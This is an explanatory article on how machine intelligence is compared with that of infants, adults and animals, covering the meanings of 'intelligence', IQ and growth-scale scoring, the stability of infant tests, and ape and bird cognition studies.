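# Human, adult human and animal intelligence in debates about machine intelligence

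## What does "intelligence" mean when machines are compared with people and animals?

People compared machines with human minds before the field of artificial intelligence (AI) had a name, and they have since added animals to the comparison. Most of these comparisons rest on the word "intelligence", which each field uses differently. Psychologists use it mainly for differences between people in reasoning, memory and problem-solving, biologists for what animals work out without language, and computer scientists for what programs can do. A claim that a machine is "as intelligent as" something also needs a comparison class, the group the machine is measured against. People have compared machines with infants, typical adults, leading experts and various animals, and the answer depends on which group they choose.

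### One model against four comparison classes

Claude, made by Anthropic, is a language model, a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write text and computer code, answer questions and, in current versions, interpret pictures. The results that follow come from several versions of Claude.

Claude does extremely well compared with leading mathematicians. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude to produce 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and that two independent groups confirmed the proof a day later. It is harder to settle how much of the credit belongs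 to Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics.

Two tests comparing models with typical adults had opposite results. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six models 85 visual problems of 17 kinds, such as counting tangled loops and counting separate regions. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of them, while three human participants averaged 96.1%. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models judged where objects stood in a scene after something in it had moved. On questions that depended on a distance, people were right 71.3% of the time and Claude Fable 5.1 was right 80.6% of the time. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so the gap is only indicative.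 Still, anyone who assumes that adults get such questions right would be holding Claude to a standard these people did not meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of human competence.

Claude is not the only model with uneven abilities. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each answered correctly by three ordinary people. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them with three attempts at each, and only 27.5% of the counting questions. But Su and colleagues also removed questions that were easy for models, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model misreads an ordinary picture.

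A one-year-old says about six words, according to *English-Learning Infants' Developing Sound System Guides Their Early Word Learning*, while Claude writes essays. But the child comes out ahead when they are compared by how much language each needed to learn from. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, Frank (2026) estimates that children hear at most 30 to 40 million words by the age of three. Language models routinely train on trillions, at least 25,000 times as many. Infants can also learn from limited evidence. *Semantic priming supports infants' ability to learn names of unseen objects* showed that 15-month-olds can pick up something of a new noun's meaning while the object is out of sight, by tracking where they looked once it appeared.

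A New Caledonian crow can work a twig into a hook and use it to fish food out of a hole. *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reports that no other animal is known to make hooks in the wild. Claude can explain how to make the hook, but it has no bill or hands to make one, and if an engineer gave it a robot arm, the test would partly measure the arm. Whether Claude or the crow does better depends on whether the tester asks for an explanation or a hook.

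### Five senses of the word

In the one-year-old example, the answer changed even though the comparison class stayed the same, because "intelligence" first meant what the child can do and then how efficiently the child learns. Debates about AI use the word in at least five senses.

| Sense | Infant | Adult | Animal | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning capacity: how well and how cheaply a system acquires new skills or knowledge | Begins to grasp a noun before seeing the object | Remembers a colleague's name after one introduction | A rat learns a maze in a few runs | What a language model gains from each further million words of training |
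| Attained ability: what a system can do now, after whatever training, schooling or evolution it has had | Says six words | Reads, drives, does arithmetic | A grown crow makes hooked tools | Claude writes code and proofs |
| Rank among members of one population | 90th percentile for vocabulary at that age | An IQ of 115 | The quickest learner in a flock | First of eight models on a benchmark |
| Success at goals across environments | Gets fed in almost any household, mostly by crying | Finds work and friends after moving abroad | A rat feeds itself in a barn, a sewer or a ship | One program learns many different video games |
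| Abilities typical of a species | Learns to walk | Speaks a language | A pigeon flies home | Machines have no species; the nearest equivalent is what every copy of a model can do |

Learning capacity is difficult to measure fairly. Frank fitted growth curves to the vocabularies of 1,841 children and estimated how the value of experience changes with age. An exponent of 1 would mean that children learn equally from each word they hear, whatever their age. The estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3, so children learn far more from words they hear later. For GPT-2, a small, older language model that Frank trained on 24 million words of speech to children, the exponent stayed near 1. Current models can often use a new word after one explanation in the user's request, which seems as quick as a child's learning. But Frank points out that this ability usually emerges only after training on vastly more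 data than children receive. Whether a language model learns efficiently therefore depends on whether one counts the data used in its original training.

Most intelligence tests rank people. An IQ is a normalized score that only has meaning in comparison with other people's scores. A rank doesn't show how much ability someone has. For example, a two-year-old at the 90th percentile for their age in vocabulary knows fewer words than an average six-year-old. The general factor (g) also depends on a population, because it is a statistical summary of how test scores tend to correlate across that population's members. Whether other species have a general factor is a separate question. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, considers IQ tests fairly successful at distinguishing between people but badly suited to animals and machines, because the tests centre on humans,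 and partly on problems that adults often face.

Many computer scientists prefer to define intelligence as success at goals. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, defines it as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, a definition close to that of Shane Legg, a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind. The variety matters most. Shanahan describes running DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari video games from scratch and reached or passed human level in many of them. It played Space Invaders badly for hours before it improved, so the same program looks strong on success at goals, at least within Atari games, but weak on learning capacity. Ability without variety is usually called narrow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples that bats interpret sonar better than people do and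 calculators beat people at arithmetic. AI with broad abilities is commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most definitions of AGI refer to humans, but they differ in which humans they mean.

Abilities typical of a species are easy to mistake for individual cleverness. Pigeons can find their way home over more than 100 kilometres, but as Pothos and Widdows (2025) observe in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, we would not call a particular pigeon intelligent for it, any more than we would a person for learning to walk. In 2002 a captive crow named Betty bent a straight piece of garden wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube, which looked like a spontaneous solution to a new problem. Rutz and colleagues later gave 18 wild-caught crows natural materials, and 10 of them bent their hooked tools in much the same ways. Betty had come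 from the wild as a young bird and may have been following an existing routine. The wire-bending is therefore no longer proof that Betty understood the task, although Rutz and colleagues do not rule it out.

Goffin's cockatoos are a cleaner test of learning capacity because they don't build nests and haven't been seen to use tools habitually in the wild. In *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* (2017), Laumer, Bugnyar and colleagues gave 13 of them a similar problem. None solved it on the first trial. Three eventually bent hooks, one without earlier experience of hooks. Laumer and colleagues note that children fail the wire task up to the age of five, and most succeed only at eight. A cockatoo's success on this one task is not a good reason to conclude that it has the mind of an eight-year-old.

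### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing had already separated some of these senses when he divided the adult mind into three components: its initial state, say at birth; the education it has received; and other experience that nobody would call education (Turing, 1950). An infant has the initial state and very little of the other two, so it can without contradiction have a high capacity to learn and low attained ability.

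Turing used this division to propose that engineers write a program to imitate a child and then teach it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program would be easy to write. As a first approximation, he expected it to need as much teaching as a human child. Language models follow the proposal in outline, since their abilities come from training, but the amount of teaching is very different from a child's, at least when measured in words.

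Evolution complicates even that comparison. Turing matched the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, and changes in that structure to mutation. A newborn's initial state is thus the result of a long process, and it is not obvious whether training a language model corresponds to a child's schooling or partly to the evolution that came before it. If it corresponds partly to evolution, the factor of 25,000 compares a model's whole history with only the last three years of the child's. Infants do learn from far less data, but they may owe much of that ability to evolution.

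### What a test result shows

All five senses concern what a system is like, but testers can observe only its behaviour. Cognitive scientists therefore separate competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does under given test conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers comparing people with machines have neglected this distinction. Infants, for example, look longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. When they drop their favourite toys, the reason may be poor control of their hands rather than ignorance of gravity.

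A subject may still fail under better test conditions. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and Firestone takes this as better evidence of a missing competence than any chimpanzee's failure to speak. Claude's 3.5% on the visual problems could reflect the test conditions, as with the dropped toys, or a missing competence, as with Nim, and the score alone does not show which.

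A good score can also mislead. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that successfully identified malignant skin cancers in photographs, but used the presence of a ruler as an important cue because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

### Equivocation

An argument equivocates when a word changes meaning partway through it. For example, someone might argue that Anna, who is six, is tall, that tall people can reach the top shelf, and that Anna can therefore reach the top shelf. Each premise is true as a speaker would normally mean it, but "tall" means tall for a six-year-old in the first premise and tall for an adult in the second.

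Arguments about AI fail when they use evidence about one comparison class, or one sense of "intelligence", to support a conclusion about another. An enthusiast may reason that Claude has outdone the best mathematicians, that the best mathematicians are more intelligent than most people, and that Claude can therefore do whatever most people can. The last step does not follow, because Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A sceptic may start from the tangled loops, decide that Claude is less intelligent than an ordinary adult, and infer that it cannot do an expert's work. But the loops are evidence about one kind of seeing and have no bearing on number theory. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* identifies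 shifts in the meaning of borrowed words, including "intelligence", as one cause of the confusion in such debates.

Vagueness is a different problem from switching between meanings. Nobody can give the exact height at which a six-year-old becomes tall, but a parent and a doctor can use the word for years without misleading each other. Setting the cutoff at 125 centimetres would not help a tall six-year-old reach a high shelf. Similarly, researchers could agree on exactly how many environments a program must master to count as intelligent, and still switch from using "intelligence" to mean success at goals to using it to mean rank or attained ability.

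People can also disagree openly about what "intelligence" ought to mean. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, hold that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, and that measuring AI against individuals misses most of it. They state this definition plainly, so readers can accept or reject it. Their conclusion that the idea of AI surpassing human intelligence is more hype than insight is harder to defend, because by their own account the people who predict this are measuring AI against individuals. A collective standard may show that the prediction is badly named or matters less than it seems to, but not that it is false.

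## Is intelligence the same thing in an infant, a child and an adult?

People who say a program is as intelligent as a six-year-old treat intelligence as one quantity that grows from birth to adulthood. IQ scores cannot support that assumption, because they only rank people against others of the same age.

### Mental age and IQ

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon wanted to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. In 1908 they arranged test questions by the age at which most children could answer them. This let them give each child a mental age, the age at which the average child obtains the same score. Later psychologists divided it by the child's actual age:

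ratio IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

An eight-year-old who scores like an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 125. The formula fails for adults, because average scores do not keep rising with age. A healthy forty-year-old who scores like an average twenty-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 50. Modern tests therefore use a deviation IQ:

deviation IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations between a person's score and the average for their age group. The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread. Suppose six-year-olds answer an average of 12 of a test's 60 questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 4, and thirty-year-olds answer an average of 45 correctly, with a standard deviation of 6.

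| Test-taker | Correct answers | Compared with | z | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average child | 12 | Six-year-olds | 0 | 100 |
| Average adult | 45 | Thirty-year-olds | 0 | 100 |
| Bright child | 18 | Six-year-olds | 1.5 | 122.5 |
| Machine | 30 | Six-year-olds | 4.5 | 167.5 |
| Machine | 30 | Thirty-year-olds | −2.5 | 62.5 |

IQ compares a person's score with the scores of others the same age, so the average child and the average adult both have an IQ of 100, although the adult answered almost four times as many questions. The bright child has a higher IQ than the average adult despite answering fewer than half as many questions. The machine is a prodigy if compared with children and far below average if compared with adults. A person's age determines the comparison group, but nothing comparable determines it for a machine, so the machine's IQ is undefined.

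Ratio IQ is not a useful measure for AI models. A model released two months ago that scores like an average eighteen-year-old would have a ratio IQ of 10,800. Testers could instead compare models only with each other, but then an IQ of 100 would mean "average for these models", and a model's IQ would fall whenever better ones joined the group.

Mental age does not depend on the test-taker's actual age, so a tester can assign one to a model by looking up the age at which the average child gets the same number of questions right. But that age may be a poor guide to the model's other abilities. It is a fair guide for a child, since a child who reads like a ten-year-old can usually also count, draw and follow a story. A model might match eighteen-year-olds on vocabulary and three-year-olds on counting objects in a picture. Its average mental age of ten and a half would describe neither ability,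 and a different choice of tests would produce a different average.

The same IQ can mean different things even in two adults. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* that reasoning, working memory and speed begin to decline after young adulthood, while knowledge keeps growing into late adulthood. If a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both score 100, the younger will usually be better at unfamiliar puzzles and the older will usually know more words.

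### Growth scales

Some tests do put all ages on one scale. The Woodcock-Johnson, an American set of tests for people from early childhood to old age, has a W score on which 500 is roughly the average for a ten-year-old. People and questions share the same units. If d is the person's score minus the question's difficulty, then

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + 9^(−d/20))

Someone whose score equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 75% for someone 10 points higher and 90% for someone 20 points higher. A rise from 480 to 500 therefore improves the odds of a correct answer by the same factor as a rise from 500 to 520, whether the person is five or fifty. The fourth edition of the Bayley Scales, a widely used test for infants and toddlers, has similar scores called growth scale values, which its publisher lists alongside age equivalents and percentile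 ranks (Pearson, 2019).

Each ability needs its own growth scale, and a score of 500 in vocabulary has no fixed relation to 500 in reasoning. The formula assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. This is roughly true of people, since almost anyone who can define "reluctant" can define "dog". It may not be true of a model that solves problems people find hard and fails ones they find easy. A tester could still calculate a W score for that model, but the score would not predict which questions the model gets right.

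Test-makers also cannot sensibly give a baby and an adult the same questions, so they link distant ages through a chain of overlapping tests, each sharing some questions with the next. The questions at one end of a long chain may measure a different ability from those at the other.

### How well infant tests predict later scores

If infant and adult tests measured the same ability, one would expect high-scoring babies to become high-scoring adults. Researchers check this with correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

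Koshy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and predictability of Bayley Scales of Infant and Toddler Development*, recruited 251 newborns in poor neighbourhoods of Vellore, south India, and tested most of them repeatedly until they were nine. The Bayley Scales they used cover movement, language and early cognition. Gustavson, Borriello and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood*, analysed data on 1,098 American twins followed for about 30 years. *The predictive value of developmental assessments at 1 and 2* (2018) covers 521 children, and Breit's team pooled 205 samples with 87,408 people.

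| Age at first test | Age at later test | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 years | .21 to .30 | Koshy and colleagues |
| 7 to 9 months | About 29 years | .16 and .18 | Gustavson and colleagues |
| 2 years | 6 years | .46 | *The predictive value of developmental assessments at 1 and 2* |
| 3 years | 5 years | .40 to .49 | Koshy and colleagues |
| 5 to 7 years | 7 to 9 years | .70 to .79 | Koshy and colleagues |
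| 20 years | 25 years | .76 (.80 for general intelligence) | Breit and colleagues |

The two figures for the twins come from separate measures of how much a baby preferred new toys to familiar ones and how well it stayed on task. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in one score that the other accounts for, which here is about 3% for each measure. CU Boulder's *What does a baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence?* (2025) gives a figure of about 13% for the infant tests, presumably by combining all seven measures. Either way, most of the differences between adults remain unexplained. A study in Bogotá, *Predictive validity in middle childhood of short tests of early childhood development*, found that Bayley scores from before 12 months did not significantly predict later IQ.

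Intelligence scores become much steadier during childhood. Psychologists have suggested using a score to make decisions about an individual only if the correlation between tests is at least .80. According to Breit and colleagues, general intelligence scores from children under six do not reach that level. Scores from eight-year-olds meet it for almost two years, and scores from adults for about six. Their search excluded records that mentioned infants in the title or abstract, so their results are a better guide to preschoolers than to babies.

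### A different ability or a poor test?

Psychologists disagree about why the early correlations are so low. Some think an infant's intelligence is a different thing from an adult's. Others think it is much the same thing, but that infant tests have low construct validity, meaning they measure infants' intelligence poorly.

Measures of infant attention and memory seem to predict later IQ better than general infant tests do. A baby who sees the same picture repeatedly gradually stops looking at it, and researchers can time how quickly this happens. They can also test whether the baby recognises something it has seen before. *A meta-analysis of infant habituation and recognition memory performance* (1993) found that such measures from the first year predicted IQ between the ages of one and eight, with an average correlation of .36 and a median of .45. Those figures are higher than most results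 from general infant tests, but they include samples of children at risk of developmental problems, and unusually large differences between children can raise a correlation.

Random error explains some of the instability in infants' and young children's scores, but probably not all of it. Hedrih (2025), in *Cognitive ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds*, reports that the infant measures in the twin study were much less reliable than the tests for older ages. When Breit and colleagues corrected for error, which they could do for only 45 samples, correlations rose at every age, but young children's scores were still much less stable than adults'.

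The argument that the ability itself changes rests partly on the content of the tests, which score babies on babbling, grasping and paying attention, and adults on vocabulary and reasoning. The genetic evidence also fits. Gustavson and colleagues calculated polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic differences associated with adult ability or with years of education. These scores predicted the twins' test results from the age of one or two onward, but not their results as infants. Infants could be using different abilities, though noisy infant tests would produce the same pattern.

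Correlations between test scores at different ages cannot settle the question alone. Scores could correlate weakly even if they measured a single unchanging ability, because children develop at different speeds and may overtake one another, just as a short toddler can become a tall adult. Different abilities could also correlate strongly, as vocabulary at five might with algebra marks at fifteen. The evidence does rule out treating a baby's test score as an early measure of its adult IQ.

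### What young children know

Researchers have also underestimated children who are old enough to talk. Jean Piaget showed children two equal rows of counters and then spread one row out. Children aged five or younger typically said that the longer row had more counters, and Piaget concluded that they lacked a concept of number. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, objected that psychologists were judging preschoolers by tasks suited to older children. They treated each task as the only test of a capacity, so a child who failed it appeared to lack the capacity.

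In Gelman's own experiments, children between two and a half and five got used to seeing a set with a certain number of objects, and the experimenter then secretly changed it. When an object had vanished or appeared, the children said that something must have been taken away or added. When the experimenter had only stretched the row or swapped an object for a different one, they noticed the change but insisted that the number was the same.

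Training studies support the same conclusion. In one that Gelman describes, first-graders who had failed Piaget-style tasks heard other children argue about whether weight and mass had changed. Afterwards they did much better, even on number tasks, which the discussion had not covered. Gelman doubts that they could have learned so much from a short discussion unless they already understood part of it.

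Gelman found that preschoolers had a limited ability with number, where Piaget's task had suggested they had none. They succeeded only with sets of about two to five objects and relied on counting them. Gelman did not claim that they understand number as well as older children do.

Other psychologists went further and argued that some of a child's concepts differ in kind from an adult's. Carey (1988), in *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, describes a four-year-old who agreed that dogs have baby dogs and cats have baby cats. When his mother asked whether worms have baby worms, he said after a long pause that they have short worms. If Carey is right, he thought of babies as small, helpless creatures that needed looking after, and a small worm seemed to him no more helpless than a big one. That would mean he was using the word "baby" for a different idea from his mother's,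 not just missing some facts about babies. Carey acknowledges that the story also fits a simpler explanation, that the boy had the ordinary concept and a mistaken belief about worms.

Some knowledge seems to be present very early and last for life. *Core Knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) argues that infants have at least four separate systems, for objects, the actions of agents, number and the shape of their surroundings. The object system, for example, leads babies to expect an object to hold together and move along a continuous path. The number system is approximate, so six-month-olds can tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 12. Critics reply that much of the evidence rests on how long babies look at a display, and that these looking times may have simpler explanations.

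If Spelke and Kinzler are right, a baby starts with several specialised abilities that adults still use, rather than at the bottom of a single scale. So the claim that a machine lacks "even the intelligence of a baby" may mean that it is bad at following objects, which is a specific and testable weakness. It does not follow that the machine is worse at everything that people learn later.

### Where children do better than adults

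On some tasks children learn more readily than adults. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues (2014), in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, showed four- and five-year-olds and adults a machine that switched on when certain objects were placed on it. Some participants first saw that a single object could set it off. Others saw a more unusual rule, in which only one particular pair of objects worked.

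Everyone then watched the same events with three new objects, D, E and F. D failed alone three times, E failed alone once, and D and F together worked twice. If one object is enough, F must be responsible and D does nothing. If the machine needs two, D matters as well. Among participants who had seen the unusual rule, children were more likely than adults to apply it to the new objects. The adults tended to go back to the idea that one object was enough.

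Alison Gopnik, one of the experimenters, sees this as part of the purpose of childhood. Gopnik (1996), in *The Scientist as Child*, had already proposed that evolution gave children powerful ways of building theories about the world, together with a long period in which adults take care of their survival. Gopnik later described this with two terms from computer science, exploration (trying many possibilities, including unlikely ones) and exploitation (using what one already knows to get results). Children are free to explore because adults provide for them.

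Later experiments supported the idea but complicated it. In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history from childhood to adolescence to adulthood*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) found that preschoolers were the best at learning an unusual rule about a machine, and that this flexibility declined with age. When the rule was about people's behaviour, adolescents were as flexible as preschoolers, and both did better than six-year-olds and adults.

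Adults do better than children on most tasks. Memory, speed, reasoning and knowledge all improve during childhood, and a five-year-old would do badly on almost any test designed for adults. The adults' assumption in the experiment was also reasonable, because most switches and buttons do work one at a time, so it usually saves effort. A learner with weaker assumptions will do better when the rule is strange but may need more evidence when it is ordinary. The results show that children differ from adults in more than speed and knowledge, and that learning capacity does not rise with age on every task, but they do not show that children have a greater learning capacity overall.

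### Machines with a human age

Researchers and commentators have nevertheless given AI systems human ages. The claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

In *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2013) gave the verbal part of a real intelligence test for young children to ConceptNet 4, a program built on a large collection of everyday facts. They wrote short programs to translate the questions, such as why people shake hands, into a form that it could use. Its score was average for a four-year-old and below average for children of five to seven. As with the imaginary machine that had two IQs, the same performance was rated differently because it was compared with a different age group.

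Within that overall score, ConceptNet's results varied widely. It did well on vocabulary and on saying how two things are alike, and badly on questions that needed common sense. When the researchers described a big yellowish-brown cat that lives in Africa and has a mane if it is male, its top five answers were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. In a later account, the team said the result did not show that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities. Current language models answer such questions easily, so the test no longer separates them from children much older than four.

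The psychologist Michal Kosinski tested language models for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. In a typical story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says chocolate, and someone who cannot see inside reads the label. The model has to predict what that person thinks is in the bag. In the study's first draft, from February 2023, Kosinski reported that a version of GPT-3 solved 93% of the tasks, a performance comparable to a nine-year-old's. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent. The model still predicted that the person would believe the label.

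*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the published version of Kosinski's paper, used a much stricter test. To solve a task, a model had to answer eight variants of the story correctly, including ones in which the person knew the truth. The version of GPT-3 that had matched nine-year-olds now solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared with the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies. This comparison is loose, because those children had not taken the same eight-part test, and it covers only one ability. GPT-4 and a six-year-old who understands false beliefs can both do many things that the test does not measure, but mostly not the same things.

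Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared GPT-4 with adults. GPT-4 matched or beat them on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse at recognising when someone had accidentally said something tactless. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could often work out what had happened but tended not to commit to an answer. That would be a problem of performance more than competence, and it can't be described by assigning GPT-4 a single human age.

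In the essays *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 (2019) roughly to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-schooler. Aschenbrenner based these comparisons on examples of what each model could write and on GPT-4's results on exams that American high school students take, not on a test standardised on children. Aschenbrenner called such comparisons difficult and flawed, but still found them informative.

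Comparisons between language models and people of different ages correctly showed that the models had become much better at writing and at school exams, but the ages themselves added less. GPT-2 could write a partly coherent news story about unicorns in the Andes, which no preschooler can do, but it could not keep up the sort of conversation that most preschoolers manage. By 2026 it was even harder to say which age came next. Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet one of its versions failed nearly all of the visual problems that adults found easy, a combination not found in people of any age.

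## Is intelligence the same thing in different animal species?

Researchers can't explain a test to an animal or ask it to do its best. When they call an animal intelligent, they usually mean that it solved a problem, often to get food, more reliably than it would have by guessing. From this they infer an ability, such as memory or a grasp of cause and effect. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues show that this inference can be uncertain for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response. Animals' scores on different tests of inhibitory control show no clear pattern of correlation, so an animal that passes one test may well fail another.

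### What affects an animal's score

How well people and other animals do on tests of self-control depends partly on the reward. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) report in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that adults were much less patient when experimenters offered them food for waiting instead of money, and that chimpanzees did better than adults in one test of waiting for food. Orangutans beat chimpanzees on some tests that require an animal to hold back, but chimpanzees also compete more fiercely for food, so they may have less self-control or the food may tempt them more.

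An animal also has to find the situation worth its attention to show what it understands. Chimpanzees that had to beg from humans showed little understanding of what others can see. But when two chimpanzees competed for the same food, they took account of what their rival could see and had already seen.

Some tests favour one species' senses. In one that Bräuer and colleagues describe, an animal chose between two plates holding the same food. One plate was available only briefly, while the other stayed, so an animal that ate from the temporary plate first got both portions. Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish and regularly choose between residents and passing visitors, outperformed chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys. The plates differed in colour and pattern. When experimenters coloured the food instead and hid it, the capuchins learned the task readily. Most studies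 of dogs likewise rely on sight or hearing, although dogs explore the world mainly by smell.

Differences in bodies also complicate comparisons of intelligence between species. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, discuss a task that involves adding water to a narrow, fixed tube until a peanut floats to the top. Chimpanzees had to carry the water in their mouths and spit it in, while children could pour it from a pitcher. When the tube already held a little water, 5 of 21 chimpanzees succeeded, along with 17% of four-year-olds and half of six-year-olds. No chimpanzee or four-year-old succeeded with a dry tube. The chimpanzees' results look similar to the four-year-olds', even though pouring from a pitcher is a more obvious idea than spitting.

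### One set of tests for apes and children

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the best-known attempt to give apes and people the same broad set of tests. The researchers wanted to decide between two explanations of how human minds differ from those of apes. If people have more general intelligence, young children should be ahead of apes by about the same margin on every kind of task. If people have instead evolved special skills for learning from one another, young children should be ahead on social tasks and about level on physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues call this second explanation the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

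Researchers tested 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans from sanctuaries in Africa and Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, too young for reading and school to have affected them much. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, which fell into six groups.

| Group | Example of a task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Keep track of a reward after it changes place | Children and chimpanzees level, orangutans behind |
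| Quantities | Pick the larger of two amounts | All three level |
| Causality | Tell from a noise where food is | Children and chimpanzees level, orangutans behind |
| Social learning | Solve a puzzle after watching someone solve it | Children ahead |
| Communication | Use a person's cue to find hidden food | Children ahead |
| Theory of mind | Work out what someone was trying to do | Children ahead |

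Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, children got about 74% right, roughly twice as many as either ape species. Although children and chimpanzees had similar overall scores on the physical tasks, chimpanzees were better at adding quantities together and at using a stick to reach food, while children were better at judging causes before they acted.

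The size of the gap between toddlers and chimpanzees depends on the task. This makes it hard to defend either ranking toddlers above chimpanzees on a single scale or claiming that chimpanzees are "as intelligent as" two-year-olds.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that this study and eight others like it cannot separate the effects of species from those of upbringing and testing. They list five differences between the groups: the test setting, earlier experience relevant to the tasks, how researchers recruited the participants, the procedures, and age. European toddlers live with people who point things out to them every day, and most captive apes do not. In an earlier study of pointing, children did better on average than a group of apes. But two of the apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had grown up in human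 homes or similar surroundings and did about as well as the children.

Small differences in procedure can also make species appear to differ. In one experiment, about half of the one-year-olds pointed from where they were at toys they could not reach, while all ten apes first moved as close as they could to the food they wanted. But the toys were less than 2 metres away, and the food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and other researchers offered 166 chimpanzees food about as far away as the toys had been, roughly half gestured from where they were.

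Some of these objections fit the 2007 study better than others. Herrmann and colleagues gave all three groups the same tasks, and the children, like the apes, sat behind a Plexiglas window, although some apes sat behind mesh instead. The apes had grown up in close contact with human carers. The groups did differ in age, since the children were two and the apes were between 3 and 21. But a later study by Wobber and colleagues, summarised by Read and colleagues, compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. The children did better on social tasks throughout. On physical tasks the groups did equally well at two, but the children did better after that. Age therefore doesn't explain the social gap, and the similarity on physical tasks may depend on the age at which the groups are compared.

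The children and apes still differed in experience. In the social tasks, they also interacted with a human, who belonged to the child's species but not the ape's. A fairer conclusion would be that two-year-olds raised by people are much better than sanctuary apes at learning from people and communicating with them. It is still unclear how much of that advantage is inherited.

### The search for a general factor in animals

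Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* that the general factor (g) can account for about half of the variation in people's test scores. Researchers have looked for a similar factor in animals by giving many members of one species several different tasks.

If individual animals' scores on different tasks correlate positively, the differences between the animals have at least partly a common source. This could be a mental ability that all the tasks draw on, such as working memory. It could also be hunger, health or ease around strangers, since a frightened animal will do badly on every task. A general factor in the scores also does not show that a species is intelligent, because a species of slow learners could have one too if some individuals consistently learned slightly faster than others.

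Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The Evolution of General Intelligence*, make the most developed case that animals have something like human general intelligence. They reviewed studies of rodents and primates and judged the results consistent with it. To the objection that many animals have highly specialised skills, they replied that a skill can become fast and automatic through practice, as reading does in people, so an adult animal's specialised skill may come from general learning. In their view, animals that can learn a lot from others gain most from being good general learners, so evolution should favour general intelligence in sociable species. They considered the statistical evidence insufficient and proposed tests of whether the statistical factor found in animals really is general intelligence.

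Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) are more doubtful. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* they combined 555 correlations between tasks and found an average of only .185. They also warn that the usual statistical methods can give spurious results when researchers apply them incorrectly. A simple case shows how a weak pattern can look strong. Suppose that k tests all correlate with one another at r. The best single summary of the scores then accounts for this share of the variation:

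share = (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k

If five tests are uncorrelated (r = 0), one factor still explains 20% of the variation. At Poirier's average correlation of .185, it explains about 35%, and at .375 it explains 50%, the usual human figure. So a report that one factor "explains 35% of the variation" may sound close to the human result even when animals' scores on one task account for only 3% of the variation in their scores on another.

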